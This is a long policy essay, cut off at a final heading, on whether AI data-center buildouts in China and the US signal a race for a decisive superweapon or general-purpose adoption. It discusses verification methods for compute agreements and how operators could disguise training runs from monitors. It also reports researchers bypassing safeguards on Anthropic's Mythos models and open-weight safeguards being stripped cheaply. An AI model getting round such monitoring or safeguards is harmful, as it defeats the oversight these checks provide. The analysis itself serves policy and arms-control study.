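When offensive and defensive weapons look different, a peaceful state can limit itself to defensive ones, and its neighbors can see that it has. If a neighbor starts buying offensive weapons, the other states have time to react. When the two kinds of weapons look alike, peaceful and aggressive states buy the same things.

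Jervis was writing about weapons, so the comparison with data centers is loose, but it fits reasonably well. The superweapon regime resembles his top row, since the first holder could attack successfully, and the general-purpose regime is closer to the bottom row. Data centers belong in the right-hand column in both regimes. A state watching a rival build them therefore can't tell from the buildings whether it is in the most dangerous of the four situations or in one that is merely tense. A rival that wants only customers can't prove its intentions by building a different kind of data center.

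Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, yet states have managed to limit some of it. They argue that success depends on how easily inspectors can tell the two uses apart and how deeply the technology is integrated into the civilian economy and the armed forces.

Arms control is most difficult when a technology is widely used and its civilian and military uses are hard to distinguish. Inspectors then need to look closely to catch a violation, but because the technology is so widely used, looking closely exposes many secrets unrelated to the agreement. An inspection thorough enough to satisfy one side is more than the other side can safely allow.

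On this reasoning, enrichment plants are practical to inspect because there are few of them and inspectors can work inside without learning much about the rest of the country. AI chips are much harder to inspect. The same cluster might hold a bank's records, a hospital's files, the developer's most valuable model and an army's logistics plans, so a thorough inspection of what it computes could amount to espionage.

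The argument is not conclusive for AI, because a few companies control the largest clusters even though AI is widely used. Inspectors could watch perhaps a hundred sites and leave small users alone. They might also find ways to check what a cluster is used for without reading its data.

### Ways to classify the work

Power draw is one of several measurements that might show what chips are doing. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips calculate, exchange results and pause together. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes power use swinging by tens of megawatts when this happens. Inference for customers tends to rise and fall with the hours people are awake. A utility with a fast enough meter could probably tell a large pretraining run from customer inference if the operator wasn't trying to hide it.

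An operator could hide the differences in power use between kinds of work, and may do so without meaning to. Sudden swings in power use can damage equipment and disturb the grid, so companies smooth them with batteries or by having chips run useless calculations during pauses. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that classifying work by power use would be difficult against a well-resourced state. It might become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the operator's code, since they could then record the power pattern of each kind of work at that site.

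Another approach is to check how a cluster spent all of its computing time. The operator declares what it ran, inspectors rerun a sample of that work on a computer both sides trust, and power sensors inside the data center show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing done. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could add such sensors to existing chips, but the technical problems are unsolved.

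The accounting would have to be very precise. Suppose an agreement banned undeclared training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold above which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report their training. The illustrative site could complete a run of that size in about 35 hours, which is 1.6% of its work over 90 days. A 2% error in the accounts would be enough to hide the run, and estimates of a site's IT power from satellite images can easily be off by 40%.

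Inspectors could also tap the network between chips, because training sends much more data across it than inference does. Both sides would have to examine and trust the devices used. A simpler option is to limit how fast data can leave a group of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but very slow links to everything else. The slow links could carry a model's text to customers but not the much larger volume of data chips exchange in a big training run. Inspectors would need to enter the building and keep monitoring the links, but would not have to see any code.

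| Method | Access it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Power readings for the whole site | The utility's meter, or a sensor near the substation | The operator can disguise the pattern |
| Power sensors and repeated samples | Equipment inside the data center, some code and data, a trusted computer | Unsolved technical problems |
| Network taps | Vetted devices on the links between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
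| Network limits | Entry to the building and continued monitoring | Prevents large training runs, but not research by agents |
| Security features in the chips | Chips whose design both sides trust | Owners may have to replace existing chips |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Staff who can speak safely | Loyal staff may lie |

Baker and colleagues are fairly optimistic about such methods in the long run. They propose combining six largely independent kinds of check, so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them. But they expect states to be able to get around the technical checks until much more research is done, so the methods closest to ready are interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Scher and Thiergart also think most of the approaches they studied need years of development, though they estimate that engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring device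 in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

All these methods are better at distinguishing training from inference than at distinguishing customer work from research. An agent improving the next model and an agent fixing a customer's website produce tokens in the same way, with similar power use and network traffic. To tell them apart, someone has to examine the content. Scher suggests having an AI system review code and report only possible violations, so that human inspectors would not see trade secrets. Each side would then have to trust the reviewing system and make sure that it received all the code. Even a complete review might not be enough, because a request to speed up a training program could come as easily from a customer's engineer as from the developer's own research agents.

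## Two readings of China's buildout

Analysts who study China's data centers face all of these limits, and they have drawn opposite conclusions from much the same evidence. Some think the Chinese government is racing to build AI that would give it a decisive advantage. Others think it mainly wants factories, hospitals and offices to use AI as widely as possible.

### What China has built

China's government has for years planned where data centers are built. In 2021 it formalized a policy nicknamed East Data, West Compute, under which it chose computing hubs across the country and steered the largest sites toward western regions with plentiful clean energy. In April 2026 it made a national computing network one of six priority infrastructure networks, alongside water, electricity, telecommunications, underground pipelines and logistics, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing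 network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026).

Xinhua, China's state news agency, puts the country's AI computing capacity in June 2026 at 2,185 exaflops, or quintillions of operations per second, up 177% in a year. It does not specify the type of operation. If it means 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs at half its 8-bit speed, the total is about 2.2 million H100-equivalents, close to the roughly 2 million that Epoch AI's estimates imply for the end of 2025.

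An older report, *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the private intelligence firm Strider and the American nonprofit SCSP, is the most detailed public survey of individual sites. It identified 207 AI data centers with Chinese owners, of which 106 were at least partly operating and 101 had only been announced. Every region of mainland China except Tibet had at least one.

Most of the operating sites were small. The 94 for which Strider found capacity figures averaged about 3.7 exaflops, or fewer than 4,000 H100-equivalents if the figures also refer to 16-bit operations. The world's leading data centers had reached about 100,000 H100-equivalents by then. Newer Chinese projects are larger, and China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that the state-owned phone company China Mobile is deploying gigawatt-scale parks.

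In early 2025 ChinaTalk described China's chips as scattered among small clusters, many of them underused, but gave no utilization figures. By late 2026 good chips were scarce, and the price of a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan. Idle capacity and a shortage could exist together, because a half-empty cluster of weaker chips is of little use to a company that wants to train a leading model.

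Chinese companies are spending heavily, though far less than American ones. Tencent and Alibaba together spent 131.9 billion yuan (about $20 billion) on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, according to 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI，资本开支双双激增* (2026). That is less than a tenth of what the four big American companies spent. Alibaba's share was 50.5 billion yuan, up 60% from a year earlier, and its free cash flow was negative.

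In November, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that the company might lower its long-term target for computing capacity because rules on computing power were changing around the world (quoted in 饶 (2026), *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). According to Sean (2026), in *Alibaba Cloud*, the plan was for 20 gigawatts and may shrink until Alibaba's own chips are ready.

The most surprising evidence is a stockpile of H200 chips that Chinese companies can't use. About 600,000 are sitting in Hong Kong, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. Washington now allows sales to approved Chinese customers, who want the chips, but Beijing has not approved large-scale imports. Counting each H200 as one H100, since both have the same peak 8-bit speed, the stockpile equals about 30% of China's computing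 power at the end of 2025.

Beijing has let in some foreign chips, and several large internet companies have each received about 10,000. In July officials told companies that they could apply for limited numbers if they gave their reasons, and the total might stay below 200,000 (The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026)). Officials wanted companies to use the imported chips for training and Chinese ones for inference.

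### The case that China is racing

Strider and SCSP call the buildout "a state-driven, globally networked campaign to gain enduring asymmetric advantage". Their argument depends on military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of sharing technology and facilities between companies and the armed forces. Under that policy, a data center can serve the armed forces even if a company built it for ordinary customers.

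They cite a computing center in Chengdu that does general work but also advertises drone development, military databases and the analysis of combat images. They also cite a company in Xiamen that sells a military language model for tasks such as missile defense and strikes on moving or fleeting targets. The company's clients include 14 senior military organizations. Of the 856 owners, operators, suppliers and parent companies that Strider linked to AI data centers, 88 had ties to the military, the defense industry or organizations under American restrictions.

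Some people building Chinese AI also talk as if they are in a race. Johnson (2025) quotes Wu as calling AGI "a certainty" and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. Johnson argues that the Communist Party shares this interest, because the state builds computing centers and funds research while expecting companies such as Alibaba to turn breakthroughs into products at scale.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was blunter at a private meeting with investors in May 2026. According to a leaked transcript in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026), he said that DeepSeek works only on the main path to AGI and that its products are by-products. An institution that invested in DeepSeek vouched for the transcript, but the company has not officially confirmed it. *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Liang expected models to learn continually and then to develop their own successors.

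He also said that DeepSeek had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, and that it was trying to close a gap of 12 to 18 months with a twentieth of the Americans' computing power. In 王's account of the meeting, Liang said DeepSeek would train larger models if it had the chips. A laboratory's modest cluster may therefore reflect limited chip supply rather than limited ambition. DeepSeek's chips would also be only about 1% of China's total, so the Chinese laboratory with perhaps the clearest ambition to build AGI would barely affect a national count.

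But a lab can want AGI without wanting a decisive advantage. Liang told the investors that history would abandon anyone who tried to keep AI's profits for themselves, and he promised to release even his strongest model for others to run. If he kept that promise, DeepSeek could win the race without gaining a monopoly. Beijing could overrule him, and its position has been shifting. The five-year plan of March 2026 calls for China to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". Qian notes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the plan treats AGI as separate from general-purpose language models, which makes the phrase harder to dismiss as loose wording.

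### The case that China wants adoption

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers, with Liang and Wu as exceptions, compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. They release models that anyone can download, and they put AI into cars, phones and robots. A chip shortage and government policy both push them this way. The "AI Plus" initiative supports the use of AI in manufacturing, science, education and health care.

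Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that China does not appear to be racing to AGI. Most of the government's influential advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, they write, and its top leaders have not made it a national target. They see no sign of a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

ChinaTalk staged the disagreement as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Skeptic pointed mostly to government policy, which favored practical uses such as health care and industrial automation, and to how little investors were putting into Chinese laboratories. Official spending plans also looked modest or unfocused. One ministry's target for its AGI projects was data centers with just 1,024 chips. The state-owned Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) for AI over five years, but the money was also for robots, new materials and biological manufacturing.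 The Believer argued that Chinese companies would build clusters of 100,000 chips if American export controls didn't keep the best chips from them. The Skeptic answered that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but nobody had pooled them.

ChinaTalk judged the Skeptic's case stronger, especially on government policy, but said it would reconsider if the government or large investors began to concentrate resources. Some of the Skeptic's evidence is now out of date. He noted that Alibaba's plan to spend 380 billion yuan over three years came to only $17.5 billion a year, but Alibaba spent about that much in the six months to September 2026.

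Opinion about Chinese laboratories has shifted too. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa says that Chinese firms take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, but see themselves as fast followers of the Americans. In November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that Chinese companies now expect AGI but not superintelligence, which would give them little reason to race for a decisive weapon.

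Successful adoption would be hard to confirm as well. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* collects surveys that disagree about which country uses AI more. In one, from Microsoft, 15.4% of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26.3% in the United States. Low usage doesn't show that China has a different goal, because a government can aim for wide adoption and fall short.

### Testing each fact against both readings

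Both readings predict a national computing program. China's program has an online marketplace with more than 10,000 business users. This fits the general-purpose technology reading slightly better, although a government racing to build a decisive weapon might also rent out its spare capacity.

The small, scattered sites are better evidence for adoption. A government racing to train the best model should want its chips in a few places with fast networks, while one that wants every province to use AI has reason to spread them out. The Believer's point about export controls weakens this inference, and so does the fact that every provincial government wants its own data center. Idle capacity adds little further evidence, since it probably has the same causes as the scattering.

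Company spending fits both readings about equally well. Alibaba's AI cloud revenue rose 53% in a year, so it has customers to pay for new data centers. Wu calls superintelligence the ultimate goal, but he also tells investors that spending on computing power should pay for itself within three years.

The military ties are less alarming than they look. Strider found them at 10% of the organizations behind data centers. It also checked more than 2,000 companies with registered AI services, a category that includes photo editors and virtual avatars, and found ties at 208 of them, again about 10%. So the organizations behind data centers are no more likely to have military connections than the rest of the industry. And an army that uses AI to plan operations or sort images is adopting a general-purpose technology, as armies did with the computer.

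Beijing's treatment of the H200 is the strongest evidence on either side. A government that thought a lead of a few months would decide the military balance would be unlikely to leave 600,000 good chips in a warehouse, but one that expected the race to last a decade and feared depending on a rival's chips might. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) think Beijing allowed limited purchases to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while it pursued self-sufficiency. Reserving the imported chips for training is also what a racing government would do.

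The table puts illustrative numbers on these judgments. Here the likelihood ratio compares the two readings of China's aims, not the two regimes.

| Evidence | Probability if China is racing | Probability if China wants adoption | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| National computing program | 85% | 90% | 0.94 |
| Small, scattered sites, some idle | 40% | 80% | 0.5 |
| Fast-growing company spending | 80% | 80% | 1 |
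| Military ties at a tenth of the organizations | 95% | 90% | 1.06 |
| H200 chips held in Hong Kong | 20% | 50% | 0.4 |

The ratios multiply to about 0.2. An analyst who began with even odds would now put the chance that China is racing at about 17%. This probably overstates the evidence, because the items are not fully independent. For example, keeping out foreign chips is one reason Chinese clusters are small.

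Someone who believes China is racing would dispute two of the numbers. If the chip shortage explains the small sites, the probability of seeing them if China is racing might be 70% instead of 40%. If Beijing is preparing for a long race with its own chips, the probability of seeing the Hong Kong stockpile if China is racing might be 40% instead of 20%. With both changes, the analyst ends up at 41%, still slightly below where she started. The hardware is compatible with a race but isn't evidence for one, so the belief that China is racing has to rest on other evidence, such as what Wu and Liang have said.

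Qian suggests that outsiders may be watching the wrong hardware. Many Chinese researchers expect human-level AI to come from machines that learn by acting in the physical world. A Chinese push for AGI might therefore show up in robot factories and in training centers where hundreds of robots practice everyday tasks. China had about five times as many factory robots as the United States in 2024, but manufacturers also have ordinary reasons to buy them.

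Qian also warns against relying on official language. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. This is a step toward automating AI research, but MiniMax did not describe it as recursive self-improvement. Laboratories automate programming because it saves work, whatever they believe about AGI.

### Eight possible worlds

An analyst who established what China wants would still need to know what AI can do and how easily others can copy it. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman separate these questions in their 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which the website Kritik Bakış later republished in full.

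They describe eight possible worlds, based on three questions with two answers each. The first is whether AI will progress to superintelligence or remain "bounded and jagged", meaning impressive at some tasks, weak at others, and limited for a long time. The second is whether rivals can copy a breakthrough quickly, through theft, imitation or published research, or need hard-to-acquire chips and expertise to catch up. The third is whether China is racing to the frontier.

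| | Superintelligence | Bounded AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to catch up, China racing** | World 1: an arms race for a lasting advantage | World 5: a long contest in innovation |
| **Hard to catch up, China not racing** | World 2: the United States alone at the top | World 6: a comfortable American lead |
| **Easy to catch up, China racing** | World 3: superintelligence spreads quickly | World 7: a race to spread products abroad |
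| **Easy to catch up, China not racing** | World 4: a brief American lead | World 8: AI resembles many past technologies |

Worlds 1 and 2 belong to the superweapon regime, because the first to reach superintelligence could keep its lead. World 8 is the clearest case of the general-purpose regime, and World 7 comes close. Which regime Worlds 3 and 4 belong to depends on whether a short lead is long enough to do something irreversible.

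World 1 and World 2 differ in China's intentions, but both belong to the superweapon regime. The debate over whether China is racing is therefore mostly about which row of the table applies, while the regime depends on the column and on how hard it is to catch up.

Hardware evidence is most useful for judging China's intentions, though the Chinese case shows that its value is limited even there. It can also help in judging whether laggards can catch up, but only alongside tests of the models. If DeepSeek can stay within 18 months of the leaders with a twentieth of their computing power, catching up can't depend entirely on chips. Brookings cautions that some Chinese progress may come from distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one, which would make following easier than leading. A count of data centers is almost no help in judging whether superintelligence is possible.

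If China's leaders have only a slight idea of whether AI will be a superweapon or a general-purpose technology, evidence about whether China is racing should change a belief about AI itself only slightly. Suppose China would race 60% of the time in a superweapon regime and 50% in a general-purpose one. Someone who gave the superweapon regime a 20% probability and accepted the combined ratio of 0.2 from the Chinese evidence would lower that probability to about 18%.

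Sullivan and Feldman recommend that intelligence agencies watch for signs of movement on all three questions, such as the pace of progress at the frontier, how quickly others replicate new capabilities, and shifts in Chinese investment. Only the last mainly concerns money and hardware. It may also come late, because they expect that China would probably start racing overnight if the United States reached superintelligence first. China could then use its existing data centers for the race, whatever its reasons for building them.

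Their scheme classifies China as either racing or not, although they allow for mixed strategies and for institutions that behave differently. ChinaTalk considers the question flawed, because founders such as Liang want AGI while officials want practical results. If so, the same province could contain two data centers that each fit a different reading.

### How American construction looks from China

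Chinese analysts have the same problem interpreting American spending. American companies are spending ten times as much as Tencent and Alibaba, and the analysts have to decide whether this is a race for a decisive weapon, a commercial boom or a mistake.

One Chinese view is that the American pursuit of superintelligence is a risky bet. The political economist Di Dongsheng thinks China's AI industry is more resilient than America's. The English edition of his essay (Di, in *China's AI Strategy*), which has an introduction by a researcher at the German institute MERICS, presents the American pursuit as "messianic" and its returns as unclear. Qian summarizes Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, as saying that Americans pursue AGI to answer philosophical questions about human existence, while China uses AI to solve practical problems.

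Other Chinese commentators see a plan to hold China back. In September 2026, when Americans were arguing over whether to slow AI, experts quoted in Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) said that both camps wanted to contain China. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and the experts were discussing policy rather than construction, but their reasoning could easily apply to data centers. If building quickly and slowing down are both treated as containment, no American decision could be evidence against the theory.

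American writers sometimes make a similar leap about their own country. Brookings takes hundreds of billions of dollars of spending as a sign that American companies are chasing AGI, but that interpretation does not fit Amazon's plans to rent out computers. A Chinese official who read only Brookings might conclude that the whole American buildout was a race, just as an American who read only Strider and SCSP might conclude the same about China's.

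Such misreadings could make a race more likely. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Thompson interviewed, thinks the two countries really are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each keeps going for fear that the other won't stop. He doubts that superintelligence would give either a decisive advantage.

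## Which features of a buildout could tell the two cases apart

If Chinese and American officials can each mistake the other's data centers for signs of a race, counting more data centers won't help them tell the two cases apart. Who controls the hardware and what the owner gives up to keep it may be better evidence.

In 1943 the United States was building war plants across the country, and from a distance the Manhattan Project's uranium works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, could have passed for another. But the government had taken the land, the workers could not say what they were making, and the Army had borrowed about 14,700 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind magnets because copper was scarce. No company could have earned enough from a product to justify using that much silver. The silver was therefore better evidence of the plant's purpose than the size of its buildings.

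By the same reasoning, a feature of a data center distinguishes the two cases if it would ruin a business but be worthwhile for a state that expected a decisive weapon. For example, an owner that closed a one-gigawatt American site to customers for a year would give up more than $20 billion, based on the revenue estimate of Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

Governments may also know more than the investors who pay for data centers, because they can test unreleased models and spy on rivals. Suppose a government has a 50% chance of taking over private data centers in a superweapon regime and a 5% chance in a general-purpose one. A takeover would then raise an analyst's probability of the superweapon regime from 20% to about 71%, while the buildout itself raised it only to 22%.

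| Feature | Regime that predicts it | Innocent explanation | How an outsider would see it | When it would appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state seizes companies' chips | Superweapon | Rescue of bankrupt owners | Legal orders, customers losing service | After the government's decision, with days of notice or none |
| New secrecy | Superweapon | Trade secrets, fear of hackers | Papers and model releases stop | Weeks to months after the decision |
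| Military siting and hardening | Superweapon | Cheap federal land, protection of vital infrastructure | Satellite images, building contracts | One to three years before opening, but usually after the decision |
| One giant site instead of many dispersed ones | Superweapon, weakly | Cheaper construction, a single large power supply | Satellite images | One to three years before opening |
| Capacity withheld from paying customers | Superweapon | Training the next commercial model | Customers' complaints, company accounts | Up to a quarter after it starts |
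| High rental prices for chips | Both | Strong demand, too few chips | Price lists, brokers | At once |
| Willingness to sell chips to rivals | General-purpose | Lobbying, keeping the rival dependent | Licenses, customs records | Already visible, but a government can stop sales overnight |

### Who controls the chips and who may use them

State ownership is weak evidence by itself. A state-owned phone company is building some of China's largest computing parks, and Gulf governments invest in most kinds of infrastructure. A government taking chips away from companies that were earning money with them would be much stronger evidence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an extreme version, a "Manhattan Project" in the desert that runs on requisitioned chips and is easily visible to satellites.

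In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a government program to build AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Two years later, private companies still own the country's largest clusters and raise the money for them. If the boom ended badly, a government might also take over data centers simply because they were failing, as several governments did with banks in 2008.

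Withheld capacity is hard to interpret at AI labs, because they always keep a lot of computing power for their own research. Withholding would be a clearer sign at a cloud company with customers waiting. For now, cloud companies are renting their capacity out. Alphabet and SpaceXAI, for instance, rent to Anthropic although both build competing models. A company that expected AI to give it a decisive advantage within a few years would be foolish to rent chips to a competitor, though it might do so anyway if it badly needed the cash to build more.

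Rental prices show what an hour on a chip is worth to the highest bidders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, or $31,000 each. Spread over six years of constant use, that is about 60 cents an hour before electricity, buildings and interest. Rents far above cost show that chips are scarce, but customers with profitable uses can bid rents up as easily as a secret weapons program can. The shortage of good chips is enough to explain the sharp rise in Chinese server prices, for example.

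If rents kept rising while AI companies' sales stopped growing, someone other than their customers would have to be bidding. That might suggest the decisive-weapon case, though speculators could produce the same pattern. Falling rents would fit the general-purpose case better, particularly if models kept improving while the price charged for running them approached the cost. But a glut of data centers would also lower rents for a while, as a glut of optical fiber lowered fiber prices after 2000.

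A government that expected a lead of a few months to settle the military balance should refuse to sell a rival any useful chip. Washington has approved licenses for hundreds of thousands of H200 chips for China, which suggests that it does not expect this. The evidence is limited because the H200 is an older chip. Some officials also think sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, a reason that could appeal to them whether AI is a decisive weapon or a general-purpose technology. Refusing to sell would also be weak evidence, since countries do that in ordinary trade disputes.

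### Secrecy as a sign

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that both countries were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. He was right, although he had not seen any factories. The silence was informative because physicists had published freely until then.

The leading American AI companies stopped publishing the important details of their best models years ago to protect their business. If they became more secretive, outsiders would have trouble noticing and could easily attribute the change to commercial motives. Chinese companies are a better test. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) reports that most Chinese laboratories publish both code and weights, and that they charge far less than foreign competitors. If they all stopped publishing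 within a few weeks, outsiders would know almost immediately.

Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, according to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. This may be an early sign that it sees AI as a decisive weapon, but limits on access could also have a commercial motive. Chinese developers are losing a lot of money, some of their new licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and companies that win users by giving a product away often start charging later. An observer could check whether foreigners who are willing to pay still get the best models, because a company that wants revenue would sell to them, while a government that thinks it has a decisive weapon would not.

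A state with a dangerous project would also have reason to lie. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) suggests that a state might spread false information to make its AI look less capable than it is, so that rivals don't sabotage it. Commercial laboratories usually exaggerate their AI's abilities to attract investors and staff. A laboratory that had always boasted and then went quiet would deserve attention, though the reason might just be disappointing results.

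### Location, hardening and size

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for AI data centers, including Oak Ridge and Savannah River, which both made material for nuclear weapons. The department invited private companies to build there, and the sites offered the land and power connections those companies were short of. A foreign analyst could still find the choice ominous because of the sites' history.

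Hardening costs more than siting, so it is harder to explain commercially. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that burying a large data center would be slow and expensive, partly because it produces so much heat. A business would be unlikely to do this to serve customers. But a country that depended on AI as it depends on electricity would want to protect its data centers from drones and saboteurs, so hardening could also happen if AI is a general-purpose technology.

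Strategists also disagree about what hardening would mean. In the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to reduce the danger of war by making its whole AI industry more resilient. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that a state that hardens its AI projects while refusing to negotiate would confirm its belligerent intentions. The United States could therefore follow the RAND advice in good faith and still alarm a Chinese official who interprets hardening as Hendrycks and Khoja do.

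Remote locations are also an ambiguous sign. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to build data centers away from cities, so that an attack on one would kill few civilians. The result might look very much like the desert Manhattan Project they describe.

The size of individual sites is even weaker evidence. A state racing to train one model should want its chips close together. The world's largest traced site, New Carlisle, has about 7% of the IT power in Epoch AI's database, and Huawei's data center at Horinger has about 4% of China's computing power. If either share rose to a third, that would need explaining. But a state that isn't racing might also build large sites because they cost less per chip to build and staff, and a racing state that feared attack might spread its chips out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that better algorithms, better chips and methods for training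 across several sites will eventually make big data centers unnecessary for advancing the frontier.

### A model treated like a weapon

In June 2026 the US government acted somewhat as it might in a superweapon regime, but it restricted models instead of hardware. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before it gave any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered every country and Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

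Press reports traced the order to a warning from another American company. Researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and gained access to abilities such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. The letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain these abilities.

The department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and in three opinions since 2009 it had advised companies that remote access to software was not an export. One customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

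This is some evidence that officials saw the models as weapons, but poor evidence that the US government had concluded AI would be decisive. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee that no interagency review had preceded the letter and that the law did not require one. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would normally be involved in deciding whether AI was a decisive weapon.

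The controls also ended quickly. On June 26 the department let trusted partners, including organizations that defend critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5. The same day, OpenAI briefly limited its new models to a small group of approved partners at the government's request. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5 by July 1. A government that believed it had a decisive weapon would be unlikely to let foreign customers use it again within three weeks.

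Governments often restrict dangerous products that later become ordinary. The United States controlled strong encryption as a munition until 1996, and every web browser now contains it. The June letter fits this pattern at least as well as it fits the history of the atomic bomb.

None of this required a change to any building or chip, so a satellite could not have detected it. The government also did not publish its order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out. The public learned of it from Anthropic.

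### Chinese models that anyone can download

The two House committees described the opposite situation on November 20, after spending seven months studying why American companies use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

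The committees found that companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and almost as good as the best American ones. Much of their use is hard to trace because a company can download a model, change it, rename it and build it into another product. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight models. A market in which companies can build on cheap, adaptable models from many suppliers is close to the definition of a general-purpose regime.

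The committees' most important example concerns how long a lead lasts. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for general release. Five months later an American developer reported that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu was about as good at building complete software exploits, one of the most weapon-like abilities in AI. Anyone can download the Zhipu model and remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

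Someone who expects a superweapon has several replies. A five-month lead might be long enough, by Aschenbrenner's reckoning. The lead might also last longer if the leader kept its model entirely to itself. Federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models, which would be impossible with a model that has no customers. Low prices could also be temporary, because state investment funds and subsidized computing power help Chinese developers bear their losses.

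These are fair points, but the example still counts against a *lasting* advantage from the kind of AI that exists now. It also shows that widely available AI can be dangerous. According to press reports, whoever broke into several large South Korean banks in the autumn used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model.

The committee chairs see Chinese models as a threat like Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. But they fear that American companies will come to depend on a rival's cheap product, which is the kind of danger a general-purpose technology poses, and the worry about Huawei was never that its equipment would let China disarm the United States.

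The November report is more useful than the June letter for telling the two cases apart, because it is evidence of how quickly rivals can match an ability and not just of what some officials believed about two models. The committees assessed that speed using company records, briefings and tests of models; a count of Zhipu's chips would not have shown that the company had caught up.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

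Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks data centers are visible enough to support a system of deterrence, as do his coauthors Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They call the system Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Every state would expect its rivals to sabotage a bid for sole control of superintelligence before it succeeded, so none would try.

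A rival's sabotage would escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centers, and perhaps finally to attacks on other targets. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states can already do this because frontier AI needs data centers too large and hot to hide easily underground, most laboratories have poor security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.

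To use such a threat, a state must be able to tell a bid for dominance from the other work done in a large data center. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which a huge number of AI agents design the next generation of AI without human help. The original paper acknowledges that states need to avoid attacking sites that only serve consumers. Yet research agents run on the same chips as customer service agents and might occupy only a tiny part of a large site.

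Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms, because bids for dominance are rare. Suppose one of 100 large sites houses a fully automated research program, and a rival's spies recognize such a program 90% of the time and mistake an ordinary site for one 5% of the time. On average, they would flag about six sites, about five of them ordinary. The chance that a given flagged site houses the real program would be about 15%.

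### What the critics say and how the authors reply

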